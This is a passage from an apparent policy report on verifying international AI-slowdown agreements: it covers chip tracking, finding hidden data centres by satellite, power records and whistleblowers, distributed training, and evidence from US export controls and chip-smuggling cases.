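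*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that such inspections could begin immediately, since they require access but no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which compares a nuclear plant with its design documents. The same check on a data centre could rule out hidden rooms containing more chips. These measures track chips at declared sites. A chip that never reached a declared site appears only as a gap in the totals, which doesn't show where the chip went.

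### Why new chips are the easier half

The body can track new chips from manufacture onward because production passes through the few companies named earlier. Advanced packaging joins a chip's logic circuits and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates that step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Inspectors could count output at each stage and compare the results. For example, each chip model needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so if memory makers shipped many more stacks than the declared chips require, some chips are probably undeclared.

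Koopmanschap and Barten propose three measures for new chips. Inspectors would track each chip through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. The authorities would refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement by default. Any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough today, partly because halting all production remains possible as a last resort, and partly because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. Small thefts during transport would still be possible, and they would matter more if an agreement had to control smaller quantities of chips.

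This plan requires China's participation, because China makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei delivered about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, with the computing power of roughly 530,000 H100s, though it warns against taking the error margins for Huawei too literally. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Inspectors stationed only at TSMC and the three memory companies could miss some of Huawei's production.

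Tracking new chips also means that the older, untracked ones make up a shrinking share of all AI compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at the same rate and tracking starts today, the chips already in circulation will be 40 per cent of all AI compute in one year and 16 per cent in two. But the number of untracked chips will stay the same, and a violator needs a certain amount of compute, however large the world's total is.

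### How much of the existing stock outsiders can account for

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to an owner, but only 15 per cent to a specific building.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to Chinese owners, close to the 1.09 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's sales table gives for Huawei's chips and the Nvidia models made for China. Those sales add up to about 3 million physical chips. Inspectors count physical chips, so an inventory has to record the model as well as the number. An Nvidia B200 is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, while an H20,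 a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is worth 0.15.

About 4.5 million H100-equivalents had no named owner, counting the 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million spread over smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is loose, because a cluster of that size could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the training limits in the previous section, in about a month. Chips with a named owner may also not be where they should be. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China but may still count them towards the holdings of a buyer elsewhere.

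The share of the world's AI compute that outsiders can locate has risen quickly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's database covered about 27 per cent by July. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the figure at 44 per cent, across 86 sites, by mid-September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46 per cent for 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total precisely.

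That total has also grown well beyond 20 million. Epoch AI's table lists sales of about 9.7 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. If sales grew 2.5 times in a year, the same months of 2026 added about 24 million, bringing the total to about 44 million by the end of September. Google's TPUs alone contributed 2 million in the third quarter, from roughly 800,000 chips. Because chips take time to install, perhaps 40 million were running by early December. On that rough estimate, sites outside the database held more than 20 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole world was running a year earlier.

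Nearly all AI compute is probably in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners would declare it if the law required them to. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so American law could compel most of the declarations. The search would then be for compute that had not been declared.

### Why the search fails first

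Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens to an agreement as the amount of compute needed to break it shrinks. Inspectors monitor each chip at declared sites, so a lower threshold means more sites and higher costs, but the same methods work. If those methods leave doubt, inspectors can cut power to the whole building. Tracking new chips also works one chip at a time. Finding hidden sites gets harder, however, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings of its size.

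Every search method raises false alarms, and their number grows with the number of candidate buildings. If a method wrongly flags 1 per cent of buildings that hold no undeclared chips, it produces 10 false alarms among 1,000 candidates, and inspectors can visit them all. With a million candidates there would be 10,000 false alarms, and a hidden site among them could go unvisited for years.

The table shows how a site's outward signs change with its size. It assumes roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and makes the same assumptions about training speed as the previous section.

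| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | What else uses power like this | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Smelters and the largest cryptocurrency mines | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | At least several hundred other data centres, paper mills, large hospitals | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Thousands of data centres, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | 29 days |
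| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone | 289 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that. If someone does try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their conclusion that the other two tasks hold up better depends on the favourable assumptions that inspectors have continuous access and that each government enforces the rules honestly at home. It also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles.

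### Satellite images

Satellites can find data centres because the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building. Analysts at Epoch AI look for cooling units with fans on top, alongside a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. In images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, they can count the fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the chips use. In the two cases where they knew the true cooling capacity, the estimate was almost exactly right. They expect their estimates of the power a site uses for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. Satellites also need no permission from the country below, unlike drones and aircraft, which need access to its airspace.

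According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where its cooling towers would look out of place. In the US, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The designs that equipment makers sell for 1,000 H100-equivalents use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

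The main test of this reasoning is a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to establish where detection stops. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

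Other evidence suggests that the limit could be higher for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, the feature that analysts rely on most, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Twenty thousand Trainium2 chips draw 10 megawatts before counting any other equipment, so a site above 10 megawatts can lack obvious external fans. Amazon isn't hiding these buildings, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

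Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a permit or another database, and then use images to confirm the details. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Inspectors looking for a hidden site would have no such lead and might have to search a whole country. The analysts do sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

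Someone could also build an undeclared data center in an unusual place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers seabed sites, which inspectors might look for by their heat or sound as well as by sight. It is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

### Power records

A data centre's demand for electricity is high and almost constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, so an electricity company could pick out likely data centres from its billing records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and chemical plants have a similar pattern of demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency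 mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The list of candidates above 10 megawatts would be long, but inspectors could work through it.

The list gets much longer at 1 megawatt. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, so between about 1,300 and 30,000 are above 1 megawatt. Hotels, supermarkets and cold stores use power in the same way. At 100 kilowatts, a site is one of millions of business customers.

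Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation to get power records, which a government running a secret project would not allow. The records cover only power from the grid, and more data centres now generate their own. They are most useful when combined with images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still have unusual electricity use. If inspectors would find a site 60 per cent of the time with images alone and 50 per cent with power records alone, they would find it 80 per cent of the time with both, provided that the two methods' failures were unrelated.

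Other technical signals are weaker. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't observe it. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. They may be most useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see.

### Documents and people

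Building a data centre leaves a trail of documents. In the United States, a new site normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit often lists their number and capacity. Baker and colleagues would also collect records from data-centre suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. According to *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells a database of 5,000 facilities compiled from property records, permits, power use and other public information. That is at most half of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, warns that public listings vary in accuracy and completeness, and treats satellite images as an independent check on them. Outside the United States, rules on publishing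 permits vary widely, and a state that wanted to hide a site could publish nothing.

An undeclared site of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs construction crews, electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 87 per cent with 200 such people and just under 10 per cent with ten. Independence is unrealistic, since a government can threaten everyone at once, but a site that more people know about is still more likely to be reported. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and note that they have strong precedents. Witnesses can also explain what the chips are for, which satellite images cannot show.

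Documents and witnesses can help find sites of the same sizes as satellites can, and they also become less reliable as sites shrink. To hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a violator would have to evade every detection method at once. At 10,000, each method has some chance of finding the site, and inspectors would depend on combining them. At 1,000, inspectors would need a tip or a gap in the sales records to know where to look, and at 100 they could do little without such a lead.

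### What an undetected site could do

How much a missed site matters depends on the compute limit. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites find reliably, performs roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in 29 days, and Aguirre's limit of 10^27 in about 8 years. A ban at 10^24 therefore can't rely on satellites to find hidden sites, because a site a tenth the size could break it within a month.

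These times may be too long because they assume 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100, its speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. At that speed and the same utilisation, the site would need about 1.5 days, 15 days and 4 years.

Better algorithms shorten these training times further. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^26 in a year. The site could then train it in 289 days, even on the slower assumption. An owner who waited a year before starting would finish in under two years, including the wait, instead of eight.

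A compute cap is less sensitive to hidden sites of this size. A company with a million H100-equivalents and a 15 per cent cap may use 150,000 for capabilities work, so a hidden 10,000 would add only about 7 per cent. To secretly double its capabilities compute, it would need another 150,000, at a site drawing about 150 megawatts. Inspectors checking a cap on the largest companies can therefore concentrate on large sites, which they have a good chance of finding, but they would still have to worry about smaller groups that no cap covers.

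More efficient chips also let a site do more computing with the same power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A B200 is rated at 1,200 watts but does about 2.5 times as much work. Per watt, a B200 delivers about 1.5 times as much compute as an H100, and Google's TPU v7 delivers about 1.7 times as much. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI, so a 10-megawatt site has about 5 megawatts for chips.

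| Chip | Number in a 10 MW site | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7,100 | 7,100 | 41 |
| B200 | 4,200 | 10,500 | 27 |
| TPU v7 | 5,200 | 12,100 | 24 |

Assuming one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is about right for a B200 but underestimates the computing power of a TPU v7. Satellites and electricity meters detect electricity use, so a site can gain computing power with each new generation of chips without becoming easier to find. An inventory that tracks new chips limits this problem because hidden sites then have to rely on the chips they already have.

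### Training across many small sites

A violator may not need a large site. In training, groups of chips process separate batches of data and then combine their results, which normally requires very fast connections within one building. Distributed training spreads a run over several sites by exchanging less data or exchanging it less often. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to let hidden runs use smaller facilities and perhaps consumer graphics chips, which their analysis otherwise leaves out.

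Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would draw about 5 megawatts per site, below the size at which Clymer's classifier succeeded. If the slower connections between them wasted half of their computing power, the sites together would still reach 10^25 FLOP in about six days and 10^27 FLOP in about 19 months. A single site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

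How companies train AI today is a poor guide to how common training outside big data centres would become under a ban. Scher and Thiergart observe that without restrictions, developers will probably keep their largest runs in a few big data centres, where training is most efficient. Someone violating a ban would accept some inefficiency to stay hidden.

Exempting small clusters keeps the number of inspections manageable, but if the exemption applies to each site separately, an owner can combine many exempt sites into one large system. If sites below 1,000 H100-equivalents were exempt, just over ten could match a single site of 10,000. Under MIRI's exemption for clusters of up to 16, it would take 625. Counting all of an owner's chips together would close this loophole for a single owner, but not for several owners who cooperate. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend relying mainly on tracking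 chips, with the search for data centres as a supplement.

Spreading chips across many sites also has drawbacks for the violator. Each site needs its own building, staff and power supply, and traffic between sites has to cross outside networks. If inspectors had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of twenty sites, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. For small sites, inspectors would have to rely mainly on witnesses and gaps in the sales records to reach that 10 per cent.

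## What chip export controls show about tracking chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop Chinese companies from getting its best AI chips. This is the largest attempt so far to keep AI chips from particular users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the export licences and investigates breaches. It gets little help from the country where the chips end up, so its record shows how well chip tracking works without that country's cooperation.

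### What the rules cover

The 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if it takes delivery elsewhere. Policy then changed direction several times.

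| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips sold to China |
| October and November 2023 | Tighter limits; licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted |
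| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, and for sales to five more countries; most of the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded |

The H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100 but more memory. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to sell one to China (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It now considers each application separately. The chips have to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, which lets the US government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

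The November 2026 rule covers five countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but sellers must report sales to them.

### Licences, shipments and deliveries

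An inventory of AI chips can't rely on export licences, because approved chips may not have shipped. Licence records that Congress published in November 2026 show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

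*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries of these chips to mainland China were still negligible in July. In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s, after the Chinese government had approved the imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

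American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those 600,000 chips have already arrived in China under US rules but not under Chinese rules. An international inventory would need a single definition of a chip's location. Otherwise, two governments reporting honestly could give totals that differ by hundreds of thousands of chips.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It concludes that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's.

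Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from the chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. Epoch AI reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. The estimate depends more on this guess than on anything in the reported cases. For example, if half of the reported chips, 141,000, reached China and they are a quarter of the real total, smugglers moved 564,000. If they are a tenth of it, the total is 1.4 million, and if they are 80 per cent, it is 176,000.

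The other estimate starts from the grey market in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

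The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Each estimate has a range that spans about a factor of ten. The combined range is narrower because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both. Averaging cancels out errors only to the extent that they are independent, and both estimates rely on some of the same press reports. Earlier estimates don't provide an independent check either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 physical chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market model from that work, and so did an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

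Trade statistics offer a more independent method. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's export records with China's import records. Taiwanese officials record where a server goes next, while Chinese officials record where it was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. The value of Taiwanese servers in China's import records is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

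Ordinary servers fall under the same customs code as AI servers, and shipping them to China through Malaysia can be legal. The servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, so Nanos and colleagues infer that many were AI servers. They put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the largest criminal case, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025 together. Using private data as well, they conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At a kilowatt each, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

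Direct evidence of individual shipments covers only a small part of the alleged smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. Together these are worth less than 1 per cent of the largest alleged smuggling scheme. Investigators can use public records to learn which routes smugglers take, but the records are little help in counting the chips.

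### Three cases

The largest scheme involved servers made by Super Micro, an American company. Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 its co-founder and two colleagues diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the three allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. The police arrested them on 19 March 2026.

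According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone, about ten months before the arrests. BIS had become suspicious earlier and put a hold on shipments to the company buying the servers, but the public learned nothing until much later. Estimated in proportion to price, the spring deliveries contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents. As a single cluster, they could have performed 10^24 FLOP a day, passing the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a day. In ten months they could have performed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. There is no sign that one buyer had them all, but a slowdown would require finding a cluster of that size in less than ten months.

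By November 2025, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Subtracting declared chips from shipments, as in the previous section, leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because some of the chips could have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. The Commerce and Justice Departments had begun investigating the company in 2024, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), so the gap remained unexplained at least a year after officials started looking.

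A third case, involving the company Hao Global, is much smaller but better established. A plea deal supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. With so few chips, the buyer would have needed about 16 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

In the Super Micro case, buyers could pass an inspection with equipment that only looked right. Inspectors can miss this if they only count boxes or read labels, so they would also have to confirm that the machines they sample contain working chips.

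### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing time from a data centre abroad. For years this was generally legal, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. The November 2026 rule is the first broad attempt by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control it. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as preventing companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

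Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. To calculate this measure, BIS multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is about

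1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size draws less than a megawatt and could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

Some details of the rule would suit a slowdown. It adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one system among several buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips for another purpose. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

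The controls also have gaps. The threshold applies to what a data centre provides, so it doesn't directly cap how much one customer rents from unconnected operators. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The rule had effects within weeks. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and banks suspended loans for related data centres. Because so few companies make AI servers, a government can stop new deliveries quickly, but it has no similarly quick way to recover chips that buyers already have.

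### The people who enforce the rules

BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. BIS staff handle export controls on many technologies besides AI chips, including the controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

| | Total budget | Positions |
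|---|---|---|
| Requested for 2026 | $303 million | 830 |
| Enacted for 2026 | $235 million | – |
| Requested for 2027 | $450 million | 1,077 |

The figures for the enacted budget and the 2027 request come from the law firms Torres Trade Law and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, respectively. The 2027 request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers who would help with licences and testify in criminal cases. The full request is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, has told Congress that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle.

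The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms what happens to exported chips through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer uses them. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau planned to more than double the presence of export control officers abroad. More officers would help in Malaysia or Singapore, but less in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that whether the conditions on H200 sales work depends less on how strict they are than on whether anyone can audit them inside China, where the United States has little leverage. Congress is considering a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are.

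Fortune (2026) counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million, twice the value of the goods it shipped. The deterrence formula from the first section gives the chance of being caught at which a penalty of that proportion would make smuggling unprofitable. One broker in Epoch AI's case list handled chips worth $180 million that resold for $230 million, a gain of $50 million. With a fine of $360 million, the deal would be unprofitable if the chance of being caught were 12 per cent. Another broker handled chips worth $50 million that resold for $103 million, and for that deal the chance would have to be 35 per cent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light, which lies between the two. In practice deterrence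 is weaker, because discovering a shipment doesn't always lead to a fine, and many smugglers live where American courts can't reach them.

The agency also faces pressure to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 licences, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. The House committee says some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling. An agency that polices chips while its government wants them sold has conflicting jobs. The body running a slowdown would have the same problem if its members also owned AI companies or depended on them for growth.

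### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026). A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The difference in models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026).

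One reading is that the controls have failed. After four years of restrictions, and despite a ninefold advantage, the United States leads by only a few months. Chinese developers evidently got enough compute through smuggling, rental and domestic production, or learned to manage with less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that controls on chips and other hardware won't by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI.

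The controls may instead have protected an advantage that benchmarks don't capture. American labs hold back stronger models than they release, so a comparison of public models may understate their lead. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China, and that compute will matter more for research as AI does more of the research.

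Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Tadepalli's formula, from the section on limits, gives a similar answer, since 3.5^0.45 is about 1.8. At Parrack's rate, a Chinese lab working independently would make a little over six months of progress while its American rival made twelve, so it would fall nearly six months further behind each year. A lag of only three months suggests either that compute matters less than both calculations assume or that Chinese labs get much of their progress from others. Chip controls don't stop any of the ways Parrack lists in which they could do so, which include training on the outputs of American models, copying research secrets and stealing the models themselves.

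No one knows how many advanced chips China would have had without the controls. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that it would have had many more. If each chip were as fast as an H200, they would have nearly tripled the total compute China had at the end of 2025. But the requests weren't firm orders, and some may overlap. Since January 2026, Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to let it buy, so China's shortage is now partly its own choice. The evidence supports the claim that the controls reduced the number of advanced chips in China, but there is much weaker evidence that they delayed China's best models by more than a few months.

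### Chinese chips and Chinese controls

China limits imports partly to create a market for its own chipmakers. In the investment column *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the American restrictions helped Huawei and Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. James also describes domestic chips as taking over the Chinese market. The effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of Beijing's long-standing wish for independence, but both push China toward a supply chain that American officials can't observe. Export controls can therefore make a later agreement harder to verify, because Nvidia's sales records don't cover the Chinese chips that replace its own, and only China could supply the factory records needed to count them.

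China has also proposed export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a proposal covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A second AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), explains that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to offer them to foreigners through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

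American officials started by controlling hardware and have only now extended controls to remote access, while the Chinese draft concentrates on technology and doesn't cover remote access. The draft would give Chinese officials practice in classifying AI systems and keeping a register of their exporters, and the ministry names preventing misuse as one of its aims. But the draft wouldn't slow AI development inside China or provide a count of the chips there.

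### How far the comparison holds

A slowdown that both countries had agreed to would have advantages that BIS lacks. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors could visit the sites and check serial numbers. The grey market in China would become illegal there, so Chinese police could pursue sellers whom American agents can't. Epoch AI's guess that a quarter of diverted chips are detected is for a system without these advantages, so an agreement that gave inspectors real access should detect a larger share.

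But export controls are easier to enforce than a slowdown in one respect, because they apply when a chip crosses a border. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and an American chipmaker needs no export licence to sell to an American data centre. A slowdown would have to cover those chips too, including millions installed before owners had to declare them. BIS has gained little experience of counting domestic chips from its four years of enforcing the export controls.

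The people trying to evade a slowdown would also be different from today's chip smugglers. Most smugglers are traders who want a profit, and they have to advertise to find buyers, which is how journalists found them. A government or company that hid its own chips would not need buyers. A government could also alter customs records and tell its police not to look.

A slowdown can also tolerate less leakage than export controls can. Export controls can lose 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and still leave the United States with nine times as much as China, but the same loss could defeat a slowdown. The lost chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, could together perform 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed training limits, in about 44 days. This is a worst case, because smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, but even a twentieth of them could perform 10^25 FLOP in nine days.

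Knowing where a chip is would also help inspectors less in a slowdown, because most chips would stay where they are and inspectors would have to check how they are used. For most of their history, export controls only had to keep chips out of certain countries, whatever the owners planned to do with them. Under the November rule, data centre operators must also know who their customers are.

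## Auditing how a company uses its computing power

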